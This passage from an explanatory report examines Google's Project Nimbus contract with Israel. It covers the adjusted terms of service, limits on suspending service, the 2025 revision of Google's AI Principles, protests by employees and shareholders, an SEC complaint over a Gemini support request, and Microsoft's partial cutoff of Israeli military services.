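Walker's answer may have been partly right. The Intercept reported that the Israeli government agreed to follow the Acceptable Use Policy. Google's staff had thought a violation unlikely, because they understood the policy as a ban on harmful content such as computer viruses and sexual imagery, which a government "should not be posting". They also noted that if Google's terms conflicted with Israel's requirements, the reading most favorable to the customer would prevail. The policy seems to apply, but to do little to restrict military uses that Israel considers lawful.

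When Google gave Wired and TIME the statement that mentioned "our Terms of Service," it linked to the public, unadjusted terms. That weakens a possible defense that the phrase meant the adjusted version, which is still a Google service agreement. The adjusted terms remain secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Israel rewrote the rules on harm or only minor clauses.

### Whether Google could suspend a customer

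The published evidence conflicts on whether Google can enforce its rules. According to Google documents seen by The New York Times, the Israeli government said that Google had the right to suspend customers who broke its Terms of Service or Acceptable Use Policy. Israeli papers seen by The Guardian and +972 Magazine suggest otherwise.

Israeli officials had said from the beginning that the companies could not withdraw. When reporters asked in May 2021 whether Google and Amazon could shut down their services, Zviel Ganz, a lawyer at the Finance Ministry, said the tender requirements did not allow it. Data Center Dynamics reported that the ban covered stopping services "in part or whole". Two months later, Boaz Maoz, Google Cloud's director for Israel, told Orbach that Google would fulfil the contract "in its entirety" even if some employees opposed working with Israel (Orbach, 2021, *Only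 the State of Israel will decide what is done*).

In October 2025, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalized version of the contract. According to +972's article, which The Wire republished, the contract prohibits Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use violates their terms of service. A company that restricted use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Officials had worried that a supplier might "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop selling to it. In September 2025, Microsoft, which had separate contracts with Israel, cut off some services to the military.

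The two accounts can be partly reconciled. The Finance Ministry's analysis lists three things that Israel may not do: break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the companies' technology. Google may be able to suspend an office that does one of these, or one whose account is spreading viruses, but not a military unit whose use of the technology is legal in Israel. The Google documents may instead record an assurance from the negotiations that was left out of the final text.

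The Israeli papers are a better guide to Google's obligations than the Times report, because they include the contract, while the report relies on Google's internal account of what the government had said. After Google won the contract, its staff also wrote that the company had "limited ability" to walk away from the deal. So Google probably has a contractual right to suspend customers, but one too narrow to use against the IDF over its conduct in Gaza. Only the full text of the contract could confirm this, and Google is not publicly known to have tried to use such a right.

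The contract also requires Google and Amazon to alert Israel secretly if a foreign court orders them to hand over Israeli data and forbids them to tell anyone. The company must send Israel a payment within 24 hours, with the amount based on the telephone code of the country concerned. The payment is 1,000 shekels for the United States, whose code is 1, and 3,900 for Italy, whose code is 39. If the company can't signal which country is involved, it must pay 100,000 shekels. Israeli officials acknowledged that their demands "might collide" with American law. Google called it "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations, but did not respond when asked whether it had ever used the code.

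### The replies

Google has not answered the reports about the terms in detail. Its spokesperson Atle Erlingsson told The Intercept in December 2024 that the company had been very clear about the contract and the policies governing it, and that "nothing has changed". He declined to discuss the Adjusted Terms of Service. In October 2025 Google repeated that nothing had changed, accused reporters of falsely implying otherwise, and declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted.

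Israel's Finance Ministry called the Adjusted Terms "confidential". It told Globes that the claim its suppliers were breaking the law was "false, irresponsible, and baseless", and that Google and Amazon were subject to "strict contractual obligations that guarantee Israel's vital interests". The ministry defended the contract's legality but did not specifically deny that it bars the companies from suspending service. Strict obligations on the suppliers are, if anything, consistent with such a clause.

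The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has been asking Google about the contract since late 2024. EFF wrote in *Google and Amazon* (April 2026) that Google had repeatedly promised to respond to its questions but had still not publicly resolved the contradictions over the contract's terms.

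## Google's response and the checks on military use

Google, Amazon and the IDF declined to comment on the Post's report of January 2025, and Google's later statements about Nimbus have not addressed the requests for Vertex and Gemini. In May 2025, The Intercept sent Google detailed questions about how much it could see of how Israel used its services. Denise Duffy-Parkes, a spokesperson, repeated word for word the "Nothing has changed" statement from 2024, which predates the Post's report and so could not have been a response to it. Google used the same line again in October 2025.

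Google had meanwhile removed the ban on weapons from its AI Principles, in February 2025. This did not make the statement false, because the statement was about the Nimbus contract and its terms. But a reader could easily take it to mean that Google's position on military AI had not changed.

### The AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with Google's software. The version in force in 2024 listed four kinds of AI that the company would "not design or deploy". One category covered weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.

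The Principles did not rule out selling AI to armed forces, as TIME pointed out in August 2024. In a 2018 post on what they meant for its cloud business, Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and productivity tools, and that it could "not control all downstream uses" of its technology. In the same post, Google promised that it would not "support the use of AI for weaponized systems". "Support" is broader than the Principles' "design or deploy", since it can include technical help with a weapon that somebody else built.

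The four exclusions bound only Google, because the Nimbus contract left out the Principles. But Google did promise to consider what customers were likely to do. It would look at how close a use was to a harmful one, whether the technology was unique, how large the effect would be, and whether Google was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one.

The IDF's November 2024 request for Gemini would probably have passed this kind of evaluation. An assistant for documents and audio isn't obviously harmful, and Google was already selling Gemini to other customers as a general-purpose product. But the evaluation only works if someone asks what the customer wants the tool for, and the Post did not describe anyone asking this about any of the requests.

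When Google bought the AI lab DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders secured a commitment that its technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. They also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern its use. According to TIME, the board met only once, and Google soon replaced it with the AI Principles. DeepMind, now merged with Google's other main AI team, develops Gemini. Under the 2014 commitment, Google would have had to refuse the IDF's request, whatever the assistant was for.

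Google revised the Principles on February 4, 2025, two weeks after the Post's report.

| What Google would not design or deploy in 2024 | What replaced it in February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks | A similar weighing of benefits and risks |
| Weapons and other technologies meant to injure people | No specific rule |
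| Surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No specific rule |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | A commitment to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles" of both |

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in *Responsible AI*, a Google post published the same day. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people use, and that governments and international bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also described a global competition in which "democracies should lead", and called on companies and governments with shared values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

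Only the argument about competition and national security is relevant to weapons. The spread of AI might justify rewriting old rules, but it hardly justifies dropping a rule against building weapons with it. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that a Google spokesperson declined to answer specific questions about weapons and surveillance.

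No source shows that the Post's report caused the revision. The timing allows it, since the old list was still online on January 30, nine days after the report. But a company of this size probably needs more than two weeks to agree on new principles, and Google released them together with its annual report on responsible AI. The change of government in Washington is a more likely influence. *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), an AFP article published by Fortune, noted that Sundar Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. Google also had little need to change the Principles for Israel, since they weren't in the contract.

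The revision therefore made little difference to what Israel could do with Google's AI. It mattered more to Google's critics, who could no longer accuse the company of breaking its published ban if it later did similar work.

### Employees

The Washington Post attributes the figure of more than 50 dismissals after the April 2024 sit-ins to a group representing the workers.

In a letter dated May 16, 2024, nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, asked its leaders to investigate whether armed forces and arms makers were using Google Cloud. They also asked DeepMind to cut off military users' access to its technology and to set up a body to prevent such use in future. Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, answered at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and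 that Google's terms of service legally bound its cloud customers. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the employees' requests, according to four people with knowledge of the matter.

Ibrahim's answer would have been reassuring about most customers, but whether it was reassuring about Israel depended on the adjusted terms, which Google may have been unable to enforce.

That summer, more than 100 employees emailed managers and members of Google's human rights team to ask for a review of the company's work with the Israeli military. One anonymous employee told The Washington Post that the requests were ignored, though Google could have looked into the matter without telling the senders. Still, Google's human rights program invites employees to raise concerns, so it would be strange if so many of them got no reply.

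According to Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*, Google dismissed a DeepMind engineer in October 2025 after the engineer had handed out flyers about the company's work for Israel and helped organize a petition to bring back the old ban on weapons and surveillance. Several hundred colleagues signed the petition. The engineer is claiming unfair dismissal, discrimination on grounds of belief, and whistleblowing detriment before an employment tribunal in England. Foxglove is a campaign group that supports the engineer, so this is one side's account.

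In May 2026, DeepMind employees in Britain asked Google to recognize two unions, partly to end the use of their technology by the Israeli and American militaries. Among DeepMind staff who belonged to one of the unions, 98% of the votes were in favor. Because these members had already chosen to join, the result is much weaker evidence of opinion in the rest of the lab. Fortune (2026) linked the campaign to anger over Google's new agreement with the Pentagon, which more than 600 employees had opposed in an open letter.

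Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, resigned on October 20, 2026 over Google's military contracts with Israel and the United States. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement that April, using sick leave and holiday. Nimbus had troubled her for longer. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reported that after returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team asking how it could work on "AI for good" without discussing the contract. A senior manager refused her request to discuss the contract at a team meeting. Liguori then shared news articles on internal channels, and said that links containing the word "genocide" were removed under a policy against aggressive language.

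Breese calls Liguori a whistleblower, but Liguori's job was making electricity grids more efficient, and she seems to have learned about Nimbus largely from the press. Her resignation is good evidence of how strongly some employees object to the contract, but not of how the IDF uses Google's AI.

In early November 2026, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce a clause forbidding former employees to criticize it. This is probably the clearest concession employees have won, though it doesn't affect the contract with Israel. The decision may make it easier for people who worked on Nimbus to speak about the project.

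### Shareholders

In 2025, Zevin Asset Management, acting for two shareholders, asked Google's parent company, Alphabet, to commission an independent report on its due diligence for determining whether customers' military, surveillance or censorship uses contribute to human rights harms in conflict areas. Alphabet (2025) printed the proposal in its proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before the annual meeting. The proposal listed five examples, including Nimbus, a cloud project in Saudi Arabia, and surveillance on the border between the United States and Mexico.

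Even if the proposal had passed, the report would have described Google's procedures and left out proprietary information. It might not have covered what the IDF did with Vertex or Gemini, but it could have shown whether anyone at Google was checking how they were used.

Alphabet's board recommended a vote against it, saying that a Human Rights Program already carried out due diligence, that the board's audit committee oversaw the main risks, and that the AI Principles guided the company's work. By then the Principles no longer excluded weapons. In its reply, the board did not mention Nimbus or explain how due diligence would work under a contract that, by Google's earlier assessment, gave the company very limited visibility.

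León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, raised a similar objection in comments to The Intercept. The board had cited the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, voluntary standards that Google says it follows. Under these principles, companies should assess their effect on human rights and act on the findings. A company will struggle to do either if it expects to be unable to check how a customer uses its services.

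The proposal received 562 million votes in favor and 11.9 billion against, according to TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-elect Entire Board*. That is about 4.5% support. In 2026 Zevin proposed a report on how Alphabet governs customers' data, citing Nimbus and the alerts that Google must send Israel about foreign court orders. PRI, a network of investors, recorded 6% support.

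These low figures partly reflect who holds the votes. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, controlled 52.7% of the voting power in 2026, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), so no proposal can pass if both oppose it. But support was also low among other shareholders. The same analysis estimates that the 2026 proposal won only about 18.5% of the votes left after removing the special shares that carry ten votes each, which insiders hold almost entirely. This estimate assumes that all of those shares were voted against the proposal.

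### The complaint to the SEC

In August 2025, a former Google employee filed a confidential complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors. The Washington Post reported on the complaint in February 2026. It includes internal documents about a customer support request. These documents are the most specific public evidence so far of someone connected with the IDF using Google's AI for a military task.

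In July 2024, a person with an IDF email address asked Google's cloud division how to get Gemini to recognize soldiers, armored vehicles, drones and other objects more reliably in video filmed from the air. A bug sometimes stopped Gemini from analyzing the video. Google's support staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. After several messages, the customer said the problem had resolved itself.

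The customer's name matched that of a publicly listed employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company and, according to the complaint, an IDF contractor. CloudEx also sponsored the "IT for IDF" conference held the same month. Another Google employee, who according to the complaint worked on the IDF's Google Cloud account, received a copy of the first message. CloudEx and the IDF did not respond to the Post's questions.

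The former employee argues that this help broke the AI Principles then in force on weapons and surveillance. The complaint alleges that Google misled investors and regulators because it had included those policies in its federal filings. The former employee told the Post that Google's internal ethics review was "robust" for many other projects, but that "the opposite was true" for Israel and Gaza.

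The documents leave out what the footage was for. The complaint connects it with operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence. Software that spots soldiers and armored vehicles from the air could help an army choose targets or follow its own troops in an exercise. A contractor might also have been testing the product on old recordings.

Google denied breaking the Principles. A spokesperson said the company had given "standard, help desk information", as it would to any customer, and no further technical assistance. The spokesperson added that the account spent "less than a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, "which makes any meaningful usage of AI impossible."

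The Post gave the price of another Google service, which tracks objects in video. The first 1,000 minutes are free, and each additional minute costs 15 cents. At that rate, $200 covers about 39 hours of video, including the free minutes.

This only illustrates the scale. The customer was using Gemini, which may have cost more or less per minute, and Google gave its figure as an upper limit for all AI products on one account. The IDF may have had other accounts.

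Thirty-nine hours is tiny compared with what an army's drones record during a war, so Google is probably right that this account wasn't processing footage on a large scale. But "impossible" is too strong, because a few hours of video are enough for a trial before a bigger purchase, or to search the recordings of a few important flights. The Principles also set no minimum amount of use for their exclusion of weapons to apply.

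Google's point about ordinary support is stronger. Staff who answer a question about a bug in a general-purpose product are not designing or deploying a weapon, even if they run some tests to find the fault. Such help would be harder to reconcile with Google's 2018 promise not to "support" AI for weaponized systems if the footage was for a weapons system, but nobody has shown that it was.

The claim about investors is also difficult because, under American securities law, a misleading statement generally has to be important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. One support request from a small account is unlikely to meet that standard by itself. The complaint would be much stronger if the SEC found many similar cases, or evidence that Google's managers knew the Principles did not apply to Israel in practice.

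The SEC declined to comment and has taken no publicly known action on the complaint since. Its silence is weak evidence either way, because the agency does not publish complaints or have to investigate them.

Victims of the war could also try to sue Google, but experts told The Intercept this would be difficult. American courts have narrowed the law that lets foreigners sue over violations of international law, and there is almost no precedent for holding a software supplier responsible for an army's crimes. Castellanos-Jankiewicz said a court would ask whether Google knew, or should have known, that its software was used in such crimes. The company's 2021 warnings would then be important evidence.

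### Microsoft's cutoff

Microsoft faced similar reports and eventually acted on them. It first reviewed its work for the Israeli military after employees raised concerns and the Associated Press reported on that work. According to *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025), the company said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI to harm people in Gaza. It conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. It also said it had given Israel some special access to help find hostages, approving some requests and denying others. Google has not disclosed as much about the requests in the Post's documents.

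On August 6, The Guardian reported that an IDF unit was using Microsoft's Azure to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm and noted that its standard terms prohibited such use. In September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services for a unit within the Defense Ministry. The disabled services included some cloud storage and AI services, according to *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report* (Crouse, 2025).

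In its May review, Microsoft missed, or at least did not report, what it acted on four months later. When a company can see little of what its customers do, its statement that it has found no evidence of misuse is therefore weak reassurance. The same caution applies to the Alphabet board's confidence in its own oversight.

There are good reasons Google might not have done the same. Microsoft acted on a detailed report about one unit and one kind of data, and no comparable report about Google has appeared. Microsoft's contracts were also separate from Nimbus, which appears to bar Google from suspending service to the military over uses that are legal in Israel. EFF accepts that conclusive public evidence has not emerged about every company, but argues that waiting for it is "willful blindness" when the risks are so obvious.

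A ban on cutting off a customer doesn't obviously prevent Google from investigating one. The support request was in the company's own files, and Google told the Post roughly how much the account spent on AI. It could check other military accounts in the same way without reading the customers' data.
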